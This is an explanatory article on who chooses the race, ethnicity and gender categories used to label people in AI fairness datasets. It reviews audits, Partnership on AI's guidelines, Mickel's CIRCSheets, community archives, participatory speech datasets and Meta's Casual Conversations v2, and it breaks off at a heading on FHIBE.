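# Involving affected communities in choosing race, ethnicity and gender categories for AI datasets

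## How datasets come to label people, and who decides the labels

Many datasets used to build and test AI systems label people by race, ethnicity, gender, skin tone or accent. Attaching such a label to a photograph, a recording or a sentence is called annotation. The full set of labels a dataset allows, with their definitions, is its category scheme. The researchers or engineers who build the dataset usually draw up this scheme, often borrowing from an earlier one. Critics of this practice want the affected community to share in the decision, meaning the people whom the labels describe or who may be harmed by a system built or tested with those labels. Proposals for doing this include guidelines from the non-profit Partnership on AI, and several companies, volunteer groups and public bodies have tried it or something close to it.

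### Why developers label people

The main reason to label people in datasets is fairness assessment, which tests whether a system works equally well, or decides equally, for different groups. For example, a face detector, which draws a box around each face in a picture, can score well overall while often missing the faces of one group. To find that group, a tester has to know which groups the people in the pictures belong to, and large photo collections commonly lack that information.

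*WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) adds ethnicity and sex labels to part of WIDER-FACE, a widely used collection of pictures of parades, concerts, sports events and traffic. One person went through 16,256 images and recorded a perceived ethnicity (Asian, Black, Indian or White) and a perceived sex for each face. The team then trained a face detector and measured its recall for each group, which is the share of that group's faces it found. A face counted as found if the detector's box overlapped the true box by at least a set fraction, and the team averaged the results over fractions from 0.5 to 0.65. Recall was lowest for faces labelled Black. The team also trained three more versions, one without Asian faces, one without Black faces and one without Indian faces. Across those versions, recall was 83.5% to 86.5% for faces labelled Black and 89.4% to 92.0% for the other groups.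 The 83.5% came from the version trained without faces labelled Black.

Measuring that gap required labels, but the category scheme also limited what the test could find. The annotator could mark a face "Undetermined", or "Other" if it fitted none of the four ethnicities, as with Native American people. The team removed any image containing a face with either label, so nobody can use WIDER-FAIR to measure how well a detector finds Native American faces.

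Developers also use labels to train models and to inspect or rebalance training data. A classifier that guesses gender, for example, learns from pictures that someone has already marked with a gender. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) inspected a collection of 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train image models. They found that men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than expected by chance. A linear fit on how often each gender appeared alongside particular words predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two kinds of model trained on the collection.

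The people pictured in a dataset have reasons beyond accuracy to care how they are labeled. Labels that help one team find faults in a system can also help another team build a system that sorts people. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) points to China, where the government has used facial analysis trained specifically to pick out and track people who look Uyghur.

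### What a label records

A column headed "race" may hold a label the person chose or wrote (self-identification), a label an observer assigned from a photograph, name or voice (a perceived label), or a physical trait that stands in for race. That trait is usually skin tone, which annotators judge against a scale from light to dark.

One person can receive several different labels without any of them being a mistake, because each records something different. Samira, an invented example, is a Belgian whose parents grew up in Morocco. She writes "Amazigh" in a blank box and ticks "North African" on a list that includes it. Of two annotators who see only her photograph, one marks her as Hispanic and the other as White. On a ten-step skin tone scale, she is rated at step four, or at step three in a picture taken with a flash.

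Each kind of label suits different questions. If an employer rejects applicants such as Samira because of their photographs, the relevant label is what the employer took her to be, and using her own answer could hide the discrimination completely. If a hospital wants to know whether an AI system gives worse advice to patients who consider themselves North African, it needs the patients' own answers, since a stranger's guess would put many of them in the wrong group. If a camera fails to detect faces in dim light, skin tone is closest to the cause of the fault, but it wouldn't help identify an employer who rejects people with Moroccan surnames.

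*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey of the field, describes most demographic annotations in image data as proxies, because they are perceived labels, which come from annotators' judgement and not from the people in the pictures. Girrbach and colleagues measured how far such judgements differ by having two people label the same 648 images by race or ethnicity. The two people's agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.654, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between people and the team's software was almost the same, at 0.638. Disagreement was high among the White, Latino and Middle Eastern labels, where Samira's two annotators also disagreed, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian. The 0.654 figure probably overstates agreement, since the team picked the images using labels its software had already assigned,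 and the team reports that earlier studies found lower agreement.

Some researchers label a physical trait because it seems more stable than race or ethnicity. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photographs of parliamentarians, labels skin type because its creators considered race and ethnicity labels unstable. Moussi and colleagues decided against skin tone. Their images include two pictures of Barack Obama in which the lighting gives him visibly different skin tones, and they add that European Union law protects racial or ethnic origin, not skin tone. Both arguments seem right for their own purposes. Skin tone suits a test of what a camera picks up, provided the lighting is controlled, but is much less suitable for a test of legal discrimination.

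*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) criticises fairness researchers for treating race as a single variable with a handful of values, and for adopting categories without examining their history or whether they suit the test. It recommends that researchers decide which aspect of race the test concerns, measure that aspect, and report their choice.

### Three decisions, often made by different people

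Before a fairness test can be run, people must decide which categories to use, assign them to individuals, and group the answers for analysis. Someone can take part in any one of these decisions without having a say in the others.

If the categories are Asian, Black, Indian and White, none of them fits Samira well, no matter who does the labeling. Dataset creators tend to reuse lists like this from earlier datasets. Girrbach and colleagues combined the lists from three earlier publications to get their seven race and ethnicity categories. They acknowledge that the result mixes race with ethnicity inconsistently, but they kept it to be consistent with earlier work.

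Labels can come from the person described, an annotator or, increasingly, software. Software did almost all the labelling for LAION-400M. Three AI models labelled a sample of images, the team kept only those on which all three agreed, and a classifier trained on those images then labelled some 200 million pictures of people. When people assign the labels, they rarely choose the categories. For *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed workers whom clients hire to collect and label images. They found that the workers' own ideas about identity shaped the labels, particularly where the client's instructions did not cover identity. Annotators therefore influence how they apply categories that others have chosen, but hiring them from an affected community gives that community no say in what the categories are.

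Grouping, or aggregation, is the last step and can undo the earlier ones. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a test of software that helps review requests for an insurer to approve treatment. In 7,166 cases, the team sorted whatever race or ethnicity the clinical notes stated into White and non-White. With that split, a system could do worse for Black patients and better for Asian patients and still show no gap. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 uses of datasets across 142 fairness papers and found that researchers commonly deleted small groups or merged them into one large "other". The researchers in those papers often did so for convenience, since many methods are simpler with two groups, and sometimes for privacy.

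Speakers in Fairspeech, a speech dataset from Meta, stated their own gender, and some identified as non-binary. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset's creators then left those speakers out, saying they had too few recordings from them and did not want to show skewed results. The statistical concern is valid, because an error rate from a few voices means little, but the speakers who had chosen their own labels had no control over whether those labels would appear in the published data.

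### Degrees of participation

Participation is any arrangement by which affected people influence a decision, from filling in a questionnaire to having the final vote. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine traditions of research on participation and groups it into four modes: consult, include, collaborate and own. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has a similar ladder with five levels: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Informing people gives them no influence, but the other four terms are convenient names for degrees of participation.

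| Degree | What participants can do | Example: a list of ethnicity labels |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Give opinions that the developer may use or ignore | Rank three draft lists in a survey |
| Involve | Discuss and influence options that the developer has framed | Debate the three drafts with staff, who then choose |
| Collaborate | Help to write the options | Draft the list jointly with staff |
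| Empower | Make the decision and shape the procedure for reaching it | Set the rules, adopt a list, or refuse to have one |

Of the further questions Delgado and colleagues ask of any project, the most useful here is which decisions are open to participants. A community may have full control over the wording of one label, but that is a very small decision.

Deliberation can occur at more than one of these degrees. In a survey, each person reports a preference separately, normally among options that somebody else wrote, and an analyst adds up the answers. In deliberation, people exchange reasons and hear evidence before the group decides, and they may change their minds. Suppose most respondents to a survey accept a single "Asian" label. In a discussion, a Bangladeshi participant could explain what that label would hide about people like her, and some of the majority might withdraw their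 support. One developer whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed saw preferences change in this way while collecting them for a system that allocates resources. Participants who began by thinking of their own access started to weigh poverty and income as they compared cases, and many ended with quite different priorities from those a survey at the start would have recorded.

Surveys can reach more people than deliberating groups. Because these groups are small, a great deal depends on who is in them. A panel may also deliberate for months and still have power only to advise.

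In practice, most participation gives people little influence. Delgado and colleagues coded 80 research papers that reported participatory methods in the design of AI systems and interviewed 12 of their authors. Only eight projects involved people to shape the system's scope and purpose. In 74, the project leaders picked the participants. Of the 68 projects that gathered preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, 57 did so only once. No project let participants conclude that AI was the wrong solution. These papers concern AI design in general rather than category schemes, but the researchers were trying to be participatory, so ordinary practice is unlikely to be better. Critics call it participation-washing when consultation makes a decision look shared but the participants could not have changed it.

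### What audits found about usual practice

Two audits, both covering work up to about 2020, give the best historical picture of how researchers chose categories when nobody required them to consult anyone.

Scheuerman and colleagues studied the image databases used in facial analysis. They searched the digital libraries of two large computing associations, narrowed 16,505 papers to 277 published between 2014 and 2019, and listed the 160 databases those papers mentioned. Of these, 92 were usable collections of still images of people. The team read each database's original paper, website and any supporting documents. They recorded whether the creators had labelled race or gender, whether they gave a source for their definitions, and whether they explained who had applied the labels and how.

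Thirty-four databases had no information on race or gender, and 25 gave only totals for the whole collection, such as the percentage of women. The other 33 labelled gender in individual images, almost always as male or female, and 15 of them also labelled race. Six of those 15 explained how annotators had assigned the race labels, and three of the six also gave a source for the categories. For gender, four of the 33 explained the process and two gave a source. The same creators often documented lighting and camera angles at length.

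The race categories followed no common standard. One database had two, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". Another had White, Asian, Black and Indian. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection that is no longer available, used "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" and described these as "all the major races in the world". MORPH, a database of photographs from public records, is one of the few with an account of how its team settled disagreements. The records gave inconsistent races for 33 people, and the team resolved each case without asking the person. It took the race that appeared on at least half of the person's images, inspected the photographs until its members reached wide consensus, or entered "Other".

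These figures measure what teams documented, which may not match what they did. Some teams photographed volunteers in a studio and may well have asked them how they identified without documenting that they had asked. Without that record, anyone using the data later cannot tell whether a label is self-identification or a stranger's guess.

*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examines papers from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of the leading algorithmic fairness conference, now known as FAccT. The researchers selected papers with fairness terms in the abstract and some mention of race, then removed five extended abstracts, which left 60. One of the three researchers coded every paper line by line.

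Thirty-six papers treated race formally. Twelve of them left it as an abstract variable for others to fill in, and 24 named categories, using 14 different schemes. The most common scheme, used in 11 papers, divided people into Black and white. Eight papers used more than two groups, with nine different lists among them. Two used skin tone as a substitute for race. No paper used the exact categories of the US census. Only three of the 24 disclosed how they handled multiracial people. One labeled them "mixed", one put them under "other", and one dropped them from the analysis.

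Only nine of the 24 gave a reason for their choice of categories. Some used the categories that came with the data, as in a study that followed the record system of the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office. Others used an algorithm that could handle only two groups, or had too few people in some groups to compare them reliably. Others cited earlier research, consistent measurement, or the categories' relevance to American society. The kinds of reason that Abdu and colleagues list do not include consultation with the people described.

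They sampled one conference in its early years and make no claim beyond it. They also do not treat variety as a fault in itself, since different settings may call for different groups, and that seems right. A camera test and a court system test need not use the same list. Failing to explain why a scheme was chosen is harder to defend, because readers then cannot judge whether it fits its purpose.

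No later study appears to repeat either count in full. The closest recent audit, published by Sheppard and colleagues in September 2026, covers eight speech datasets and looks only at gender. In all eight, speakers supplied their own labels, in clear contrast with the image databases. Part of the difference comes from the medium, since a team that recruits and records speakers can ask them, while a team that copies photographs from the web mostly cannot. Speakers had much less say over the categories. Two of the eight datasets are small collections that researchers built with queer speakers, and both let people describe their gender in their own words. Of the other six, which were made for speech technology, one did the same and three contain only the labels male and female.

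Race schemes still vary as much as before. Anterior's test uses two groups, WIDER-FAIR uses four, and the labels applied to LAION-400M use seven. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) uses nine, including "Mixed-race" and "Other". Samira would be non-White in Anterior's test, if her notes recorded her origin at all, and probably "Middle Eastern" in the seven- and nine-group schemes. WIDER-FAIR might not include her picture.

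## Published proposals for sharing the decision

Researchers and organisations have proposed several ways to change how dataset creators choose categories. Some proposals would involve affected communities in planning a fairness test. Others would let a community run the whole data collection, and others would leave the choice with the developer but ask for a written explanation.

### Partnership on AI's guidelines

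Partnership on AI published draft guidelines on demographic data in May 2024 and the final version in January 2025, along with a workbook and a case study. The guidelines are for organisations that collect this data to assess fairness.

*Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*, by McCullough and Villeneuve, addresses the problem that a fairness assessment needs demographic labels, but collecting them can itself do harm. A company that screens résumés with software might offer applicants only two genders, reuse their answers to target job adverts, or suffer a leak that exposes someone's sexuality. McCullough and Villeneuve propose four principles based on what they call data justice, which is people's right, individually and collectively, to choose whether, when, how and for what purpose a dataset represents them.

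The first proposal is to prioritise self-identification. Methods of collecting labels range from software that guesses race from a surname or photograph, through multiple-choice lists, to free-text self-description. McCullough and Villeneuve urge organisations to stay close to free-text self-description, to work with the people described to find the relevant categories, and to keep checking that the labels still fit. They admit that this takes more time and money and tends to produce smaller datasets, which rule out some kinds of analysis.

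They also want organisations to define fairness jointly with the people affected. A company may call a system fair if it is equally accurate for every group, while users may want a system that benefits all of them or does not deepen existing inequalities. This affects the choice of categories because the harm being investigated determines which groups a tester has to compare. If people complain that a voice assistant cannot understand Glaswegians, the dataset needs accent labels rather than race labels.

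Consent is the third principle. People should opt in, for a limited time and for stated uses, and should be able to change their minds. Withdrawal has limits once a developer has used the data in a system, and McCullough and Villeneuve want teams to explain those limits at the start.

The last principle is to concentrate the analysis on the groups most at risk. McCullough and Villeneuve criticise reliance on the 80 percent rule, a common test that flags a system if it selects any group at less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule catches large gaps but can miss harm to small groups. For example, a hiring system might select 50% of white applicants and 180 of 400 Asian applicants, which is 45%. The second rate is 90% of the first, so the system passes. But if 40 of the 400 Asian applicants are Bangladeshi and the system selects only eight of them, their rate is 20%, or 40% of the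 white rate. That is far below the 80% threshold, but the gap can't be detected in data that label all 400 applicants only as "Asian".

The guidelines cover seven phases of working with data: planning and design; consent; collection; pre-processing; analysis; bias mitigation and results-sharing; and removal, archiving or destruction. Teams document their work throughout and may need to go back a step. For example, if the analysis requires more data, they return to the people concerned for consent. For each phase, McCullough and Villeneuve list the main risks, some questions for the team, a baseline that every organisation should meet and a more demanding set of recommended practices. Four of the phases are most directly relevant to categories.

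| Phase | Baseline | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Include more than one expert on technology's social effects; take in communities' views indirectly, through literature reviews or intermediaries | Involve communities directly in designing the test, including the choice of demographic data; pay people with relevant lived experience as team members |
| Collection | Let people choose more than one identity; check the approach with experts and the people described, for instance in a pilot; let communities advise | Work closely with the people described to narrow the gap between their own descriptions and the dataset's; add interviews or open-ended surveys |
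| Pre-processing | Do not reduce someone with several identities to one; infer labels only as a last resort, after consulting community advocates or equity experts | Preserve multiple identities throughout; interview members of groups too small to analyse without risking their privacy |
| Analysis | Make every effort not to obscure bias against small groups | Ask communities whether the analysis covers the relevant harms; examine combinations such as race and gender |

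The difference in the planning phase matters most. A company could meet the baseline by reading research on Belgians of Moroccan origin and talking to an advocacy group, without speaking to anyone like Samira. Reading takes little effort and may be well worth doing, but it doesn't give the people studied a chance to object to a draft list. Even under the baseline, communities can advise during collection, but by then the team has already planned what to collect, so an objection to the categories may come too late to change much.

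The recommended practices also leave open how much say communities should have. Involving communities "directly" could mean anything from a discussion group to joint control. McCullough and Villeneuve include a chart of the four degrees of participation, from consult to empower, but do not set a minimum degree.

A working group of 16 people from technology companies, universities, civil society and government met monthly from January 2023 to March 2024 to help write the guidelines. Its members included staff from Apple, Google DeepMind and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Partnership on AI also held workshops and commissioned reviews from outside experts, some of them living in the Majority World (the countries once called the Third World). The public could comment on the draft from May to December 2024. Partnership on AI's *Creating Equitable AI Systems with the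 Participatory & Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* lists the changes that followed. The most important change for this topic added a reference to collective rights to the definition of data justice, which gave the guidelines a stronger basis for giving communities, as well as individuals, a say. The process looks closer to expert consultation than to the direct community involvement that the guidelines recommend.

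McCullough and Villeneuve acknowledge several limits of their guidelines. Most of the working group lived and worked in Europe or the United States, and all the conferences where they presented the guidelines were in the Global North. They expect the guidelines to be easier for large organisations to follow than for small ones. The guidelines suit systems that stay fixed after release better than systems that developers keep retraining. They also accept that a system can pass a statistical fairness test and still reproduce social inequality.

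Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) tried harder to look beyond Europe and North America in an earlier project. They wrote *Data Justice in Practice*, a guide for developers, at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, in collaboration with the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. Twelve partner organisations, including AfroLeadership, Internet Bolivia and Open Data China, carried out research for the project, and members of the public commented through an online platform. The guide has questions under six headings (power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge) and covers every stage of a project. It concerns data-driven systems in general, so choosing demographic categories is only one of many decisions it could inform.

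Leslie and colleagues warn that a community is rarely uniform and that some of its members have more power than others. Under any of these proposals, a developer who asks one organisation what "the community" wants may hear mainly from its most influential members. The project also wrote a companion guide for affected communities, *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), so that developers would not be the only people with instructions. It issued both guides as drafts for consultation.

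### Asking developers to explain their choice

Mickel (2024) argues in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* that failing to explain a category scheme does harm by itself. Developers can provide this explanation even if they consult nobody. Her main example is the word "Black". In Australia it commonly refers to Aboriginal people, who would not be classed as Black in the United States. In South Africa, many people of mixed ancestry are "coloured", but they would be Black in the United States. If an Australian team publishes a dataset with a "Black" label and no definition, an American team could use it to test how well a system works for African Americans, and the result would mean very little.

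Mickel also ran an experiment on loosely defined groups, using records from Broward County, Florida, associated with COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. She trained a simple statistical model six times without race as an input, each time on a different mix of people. The mixes reflected the different groups a broad label can cover. A "non-White" group, for example, might contain only Hispanic people, or Hispanic people and those listed as "Other", or everyone who is not white.

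Overall accuracy barely changed, ranging from 67.4% to 68.0%, but results for particular groups varied more. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, the share wrongly predicted to reoffend ranged from 34.8% to 41.6%. The same share ranged from 15.8% to 22.8% among Hispanic defendants, and accuracy for Hispanic defendants ranged from 61.8% to 64.7%.

The figures for Hispanic defendants are weak evidence. The percentages are consistent with a test group of 102 people, in which case the whole range in accuracy would amount to a difference of three people. The data include many more Black defendants, so their figures are more reliable, though the main results are reported without margins of error. The labels affected the results only indirectly, by determining whose records went into the training data. The experiment supports Mickel's claim that a vague group can hide whose records a model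 learned from, but she did not test whether affected people would have chosen better groups.

Her remedy is CIRCSheets, a 25-question form for the developers of a dataset or model. They state which racial categories they used and why, who assigned people to them, how they handled people of mixed race, and whether the categories would make sense in another country. They also describe their own backgrounds and those of any annotators. In the final question, they state which community members, stakeholders or other resources they consulted when selecting the categories.

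A team that consulted no one can still complete the form truthfully, and readers would at least know that no one was consulted. Mickel also suggests that developers consider asking community members which categories represent them best, but does not require it.

Mickel filled in one form herself, for the COMPAS records, which place each person in one of six groups: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American or Other. She could not find out who decided a defendant's race, how people of mixed race were classified, or whether anyone had been asked about the list. She could still identify people whom the categories hide, such as Middle Eastern and North African defendants. They were probably recorded as "Caucasian", so nobody can use the records to test for bias against someone like Samira.

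Mickel checked the form with academics in Black studies, Latinx studies and sociology. She warns that it will do less good if developers treat it as one more checklist. That seems likely where a conference or employer makes the form compulsory, although even a careless answer would give critics something specific to challenge.

### Collections that communities run

Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, look to archives for a model. They argue that archivists have long dealt with problems that AI researchers are only beginning to discuss, such as consent, privacy and whose lives a collection leaves out. One answer is the community archive, which belongs to the group it documents. Such archives have recorded minority groups in English-speaking countries since the 1970s. Examples include the Lesbian Herstory Archives and the South Asian American Digital Archive. In the United Kingdom,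 more than a million people reportedly take part in community archiving.

Mukurtu, a software platform for Indigenous communities, lets members upload their own material and describe it in their own vocabulary. They can mark an item as sensitive and set rules for who may see it, use it or pass it on. Jo and Gebru reproduce one example, a 1993 photograph of a traditional dance on the Catawba reservation in the United States that local people uploaded and labelled. They contrast this approach with most crowdsourcing for AI, where contributors choose from labels fixed by researchers. They suggest that AI datasets with cultural content should likewise let participants describe the material in their own words and choose how others may use it.

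This is hard to apply to fairness assessment mainly because labels serve different purposes in archives and tests. Someone browsing an archive reads one description at a time, so every item can have its own label, but a tester has to count errors across many people. If one community writes "Amazigh", another "Berber" and a third "Kabyle", the name of an Amazigh people in Algeria, somebody must decide whether to merge the labels. Community ownership of each collection does not settle who decides. Jo and Gebru also accept that some tests of discrimination need labels based on how others perceive people, instead of people's own words.

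Jo and Gebru also acknowledge practical objections. AI datasets are usually much larger than archives, careful collection needs paid staff, and companies have commercial reasons to keep data private. Some critics of community archives argue that quality falls as the number of contributors grows. Jo and Gebru's application to AI is a thought experiment about WebText, the collection of web pages OpenAI used to train its GPT-2 language model. They describe how a team could add interviews and material from community archives to include people who write little online. This would change whose language the model learns from, but would not by itself produce any demographic labels.

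In *Towards participatory speech dataset curation*, Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) propose that queer people should plan a speech dataset together, before anyone has fixed its purpose. By "queer" they mean anyone who identifies as part of the LGBTQIA+ community, including researchers. The team, who work at the University of Calgary and Meta, also audited gender labels in eight speech datasets.

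One proposed framework for speech datasets has four phases. Participants begin by asking whom the project will serve and whom it may leave out. For example, an appeal through Queer in AI, a network of queer researchers, would mostly reach English speakers in the Global North. The group then decides what kind of speech to record, how to store it and who may use it. Next, members agree on how to work together and what each will contribute, such as recordings, annotations or organisation. Finally, each person decides how others may use their data and whether they want payment, authorship or other recognition. The group can return to an earlier phase at any point. For instance, if it decides to record several dialects, it may need to bring in new members.

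The closest working example that Sheppard and colleagues describe is StammerTalk, in which speech researchers who stutter invited other people who stutter to record themselves. Participants wanted the dataset to be public, although other researchers had recommended strict security for this kind of speech. Responses to a later survey suggested that both researchers and speakers found taking part empowering. The core team designed the project without the speakers, but the speakers' wishes carried weight in deciding whether to release the data. Outsiders might easily have made that decision for them to protect them.

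### When a more accurate label exposes someone

Speech datasets often record the speaker's gender, which developers do not usually consider as sensitive as sexual orientation or disability. Sheppard and colleagues explain that this assumption fails once the options go beyond male and female. The label "female" does not reveal whether a woman is trans, but "trans woman" or "non-binary" would reveal to anyone with access to the data that the speaker belongs to a marginalised group.

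Robin, an invented example, is a non-binary speaker who records sentences for a public dataset. If the form offers only "male" and "female", Robin's label will be wrong but won't reveal that Robin is non-binary. If the developers add "non-binary", Robin can answer correctly, but the developers then publish that answer with a voice that a colleague or relative might recognise. Removing Robin's name doesn't solve this, because the voice can still identify Robin.

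Small groups add to the risk because each person is easier to identify. Sheppard and colleagues cite a test of speech models on recordings from Common Voice, a volunteer project, in which the gender group "other" contained between 8 and 86 speakers, depending on the language. Recruiting more speakers would help, but the first to join would face the greatest risk.

Data that identifies LGBTQIA+ people can be used against them. Sheppard and colleagues mention attempts to build "gaydar" software that guesses whether someone is queer, and the use of location data to target trans healthcare facilities. Aspen Digital, a programme of the US think tank the Aspen Institute, raises the problem of companies that want to improve products for LGBTQIA+ people but also operate in countries that criminalise them. A published dataset is available in those countries too, so an answer that is safe to give in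 Montreal could lead to prosecution elsewhere.

A label can also go out of date. Some people's gender identity changes, and a voice may change with training or hormone therapy. Sheppard and colleagues therefore want participants to decide in advance how people can update or withdraw their data. Updates and withdrawals will be hard to carry out once strangers have downloaded copies of the dataset.

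A two-option list would still be worse, because it would rule out testing how well a system works for non-binary speakers. But adding a category, assigning it to a particular person and publishing it should be separate decisions. Robin might want the option to exist and still leave the box blank. A developer could also keep the gender labels for its own tests and publish the recordings without them.

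Restricting access is another possibility. Databrary, a library of research videos of children, admits only researchers who have had ethics training and belong to an institution with an ethics review board. A similar rule for queer speech would keep out many people with bad intentions, but it would also exclude most small queer organisations, including some that might want to check how developers used the recordings.

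Speakers may reasonably disagree about how much protection they want. Some may see public recordings as a way to be openly proud, while others could lose their safety. Letting each person decide may not protect everyone, because one person's decision can affect the rest. If enough volunteers publish their voices with accurate labels, someone could use the recordings to train software that tries to pick out queer speakers who never took part.

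### What happens when participants disagree

Suppose a developer asks Belgians of Moroccan origin to comment on a list of ethnicity labels. One person wants "Amazigh" to be a separate label. Others want a single "North African" label because they fear that a separate Amazigh group would be too small to test or too easy to identify. Both sides have a good argument, and the proposals would handle the dispute quite differently.

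Under the guidelines from McCullough and Villeneuve, the developer would still normally decide. Participants could tick both labels, which would avoid the argument during collection, but the argument would return when the developer had to choose which groups to report. McCullough and Villeneuve ask staff to address imbalances of power among participants and to consider whether the people described will have the power to stop a system they consider unfair. They also recommend giving communities a clear way to contest whether a system should exist at all. Their guidelines contain no voting rule, appeal or other procedure for settling a dispute over categories. Leslie and colleagues leave the degree of participation open because they expect it to vary with the project's context, scale and likely effects.

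With Mickel's form, the developer decides and then explains why. Samira might lose, but she could read the reasons and use them in a public complaint.

The labels a community archive uses depend on who runs it. An Amazigh association would probably adopt Samira's label, while an association for all Moroccans in Belgium might not. Jo and Gebru recommend that committees handle difficult decisions about what to collect, which spreads power more widely than leaving them to one engineer. But choosing the committee's members could start the same argument again.

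Sheppard and colleagues come closest to addressing how to divide decisions between a group and its members. They suggest that a group may need consensus on matters such as the project's goals, while individuals decide how they take part and whether to withdraw. A category scheme involves both kinds of decision, because people choose their own labels but whether the list includes a label affects how everyone else's answers are counted. Sheppard and colleagues call the choice between consensus and individual decision crucial and leave each group to make it. They mention one method for moving towards agreement, proposed by a project on AI in mental health, in which queer participants would complete several rounds of anonymous surveys. They add that those participants would have limited influence over what developers later did with the results.

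There is little evidence of how these proposals work in practice. When Partnership on AI released its final guidelines, it named no organisation that had adopted them and said the initiative behind them had "drawn to a close". The only completed form in Mickel's paper is one she filled in herself. Community archives have decades of experience, but that experience is in preserving heritage, which does not require comparing error rates between groups. Sheppard and colleagues have not yet built a dataset with their framework, and they expect that the first group to do so will find things to change.

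## Casual Conversations v2 and FHIBE: people label themselves within categories set by others

Meta and Sony have each built a dataset in which people describe themselves, as Partnership on AI's guidelines recommend. Meta released Casual Conversations v2, a collection of videos, in March 2023. Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a collection of photographs, in November 2025. Both companies paid the people pictured and obtained their consent, which few earlier face datasets had done. But researchers chose the questions and, with a few exceptions, the allowed answers in advance.

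### How Meta chose its attributes

The original Casual Conversations covered 3,011 people in five US cities, and its gender question had three answers: male, female and other. Meta wanted the new version to cover more countries and use more detailed labels. *Casual Conversations v2* (Hazirbas, Bang et al., 2022) describes the design. The team, from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reviewed the literature on each attribute, compared the categories that governments and researchers already used, and wrote its own list. To choose age bands, for example, it consulted the United Nations, the World Bank, the statistics offices of Singapore and Canada, and several earlier datasets.

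Hazirbas and colleagues thank Meta's Civil Rights, Accessibility and Responsible AI teams, and teams working on speech recognition and other technical areas. Meta's *Introducing a More Inclusive Dataset to Measure Fairness* describes the dataset as "created in consultation with internal experts". Neither account names an outside community group or mentions asking participants what the categories should be.

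Affected people had some indirect influence. For the gender categories, the team drew on a UK government survey of LGBT people and a glossary from an LGBTQIA resource centre. This would meet McCullough and Villeneuve's baseline for planning, but it falls short of the direct involvement they recommend. The gap is most noticeable for disability. Hazirbas and colleagues cite the disability movement's slogan "Nothing about us without us" and stress the active inclusion of disabled people, but then propose their own categories without naming any disabled people's organisation. Meta's Accessibility team may have included disabled staff, but they do not represent disabled people in Indonesia or Brazil.

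*The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes 26,467 videos that Meta paid 5,567 people to record in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. In about half of the 674 hours of video, people answer a question in their own words, and in the rest they read from a translation of Dostoyevsky's *The Idiot*.

Casual Conversations v2 has 11 attributes. Participants supplied seven of them: age, gender, language or dialect, disability, location, physical attributes such as eye colour, and physical adornments such as glasses or make-up. Trained annotators supplied the other four: skin tone (on two standard scales, Fitzpatrick and Monk), voice pitch, the recording conditions and what the person was doing. Annotators judged pitch from the sound alone, so that a speaker's appearance would not sway them. Participants could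 skip any question about themselves and can withdraw their data at any time.

### Meta's gender question

The glossary the team consulted has more than 25 gender terms. Hazirbas and colleagues worried that a list that long would tire people, so they proposed seven options. People could describe themselves as a cisgender man, cisgender woman, transgender man, transgender woman or non-binary. They could also decline to answer, or choose "Not stated above, please specify", which opened a text box.

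Participants also saw definitions. Non-binary, for instance, meant someone who does not identify exclusively as a man or a woman, which can include people who are genderqueer or gender-fluid. Survey guides had advised the team against giving the text-box option the usual label, "Other", because it can sound dismissive.

The text box lets someone reject the list without leaving the question blank. Robin, the non-binary speaker from the earlier example, could write "agender" there. But anyone who later wants error rates by gender has to decide whether to count Robin with the non-binary speakers, count "agender" separately or leave the answer out, and Robin has no part in that decision. Since most participants described themselves as cis men or cis women, there will often be too few people who gave any other answer to count separately.

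Meta lets developers train models on the videos, but not on the labels for age, gender, disability, physical attributes or adornments. A company therefore may not use Robin's answer to train software to guess who is non-binary.

### Why Meta left race out

Hazirbas and colleagues considered including race and ethnicity but deliberately left both out. They cite the sociologist Wendy Roth, who argues that race has several dimensions, including how people identify, how others see them, their skin colour and their ancestry, and that none of these is a person's "true" race. They add that countries define race and ethnicity differently. They also argue that visible traits are more suitable than race or ethnicity for testing vision systems, and that location, skin tone and language already give a sound basis for comparing groups. In their view, the benefit of asking about race did not justify collecting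 such sensitive data.

Differences between countries are a good reason not to use one list everywhere. Roth's argument is a weaker reason for leaving race out, because a team can choose one dimension and say which it chose, as *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* recommends. Hazirbas and colleagues did this for gender. They call it a social construction that changes over time and differs between cultures, so they asked people how they identify. They could have done the same for race, with a separate list for each of the seven countries. The Brazilian and US censuses already have race questions that Meta could have adapted.

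Whether the other labels are enough depends on the system being tested. Skin tone probably matters more than race for a face detector in poor light. But if a speech recogniser mishears many Black Americans, testers could find the fault from the language labels only if those speakers thought of their English as a separate dialect and entered it as one.

### The pronouns and ancestries in FHIBE

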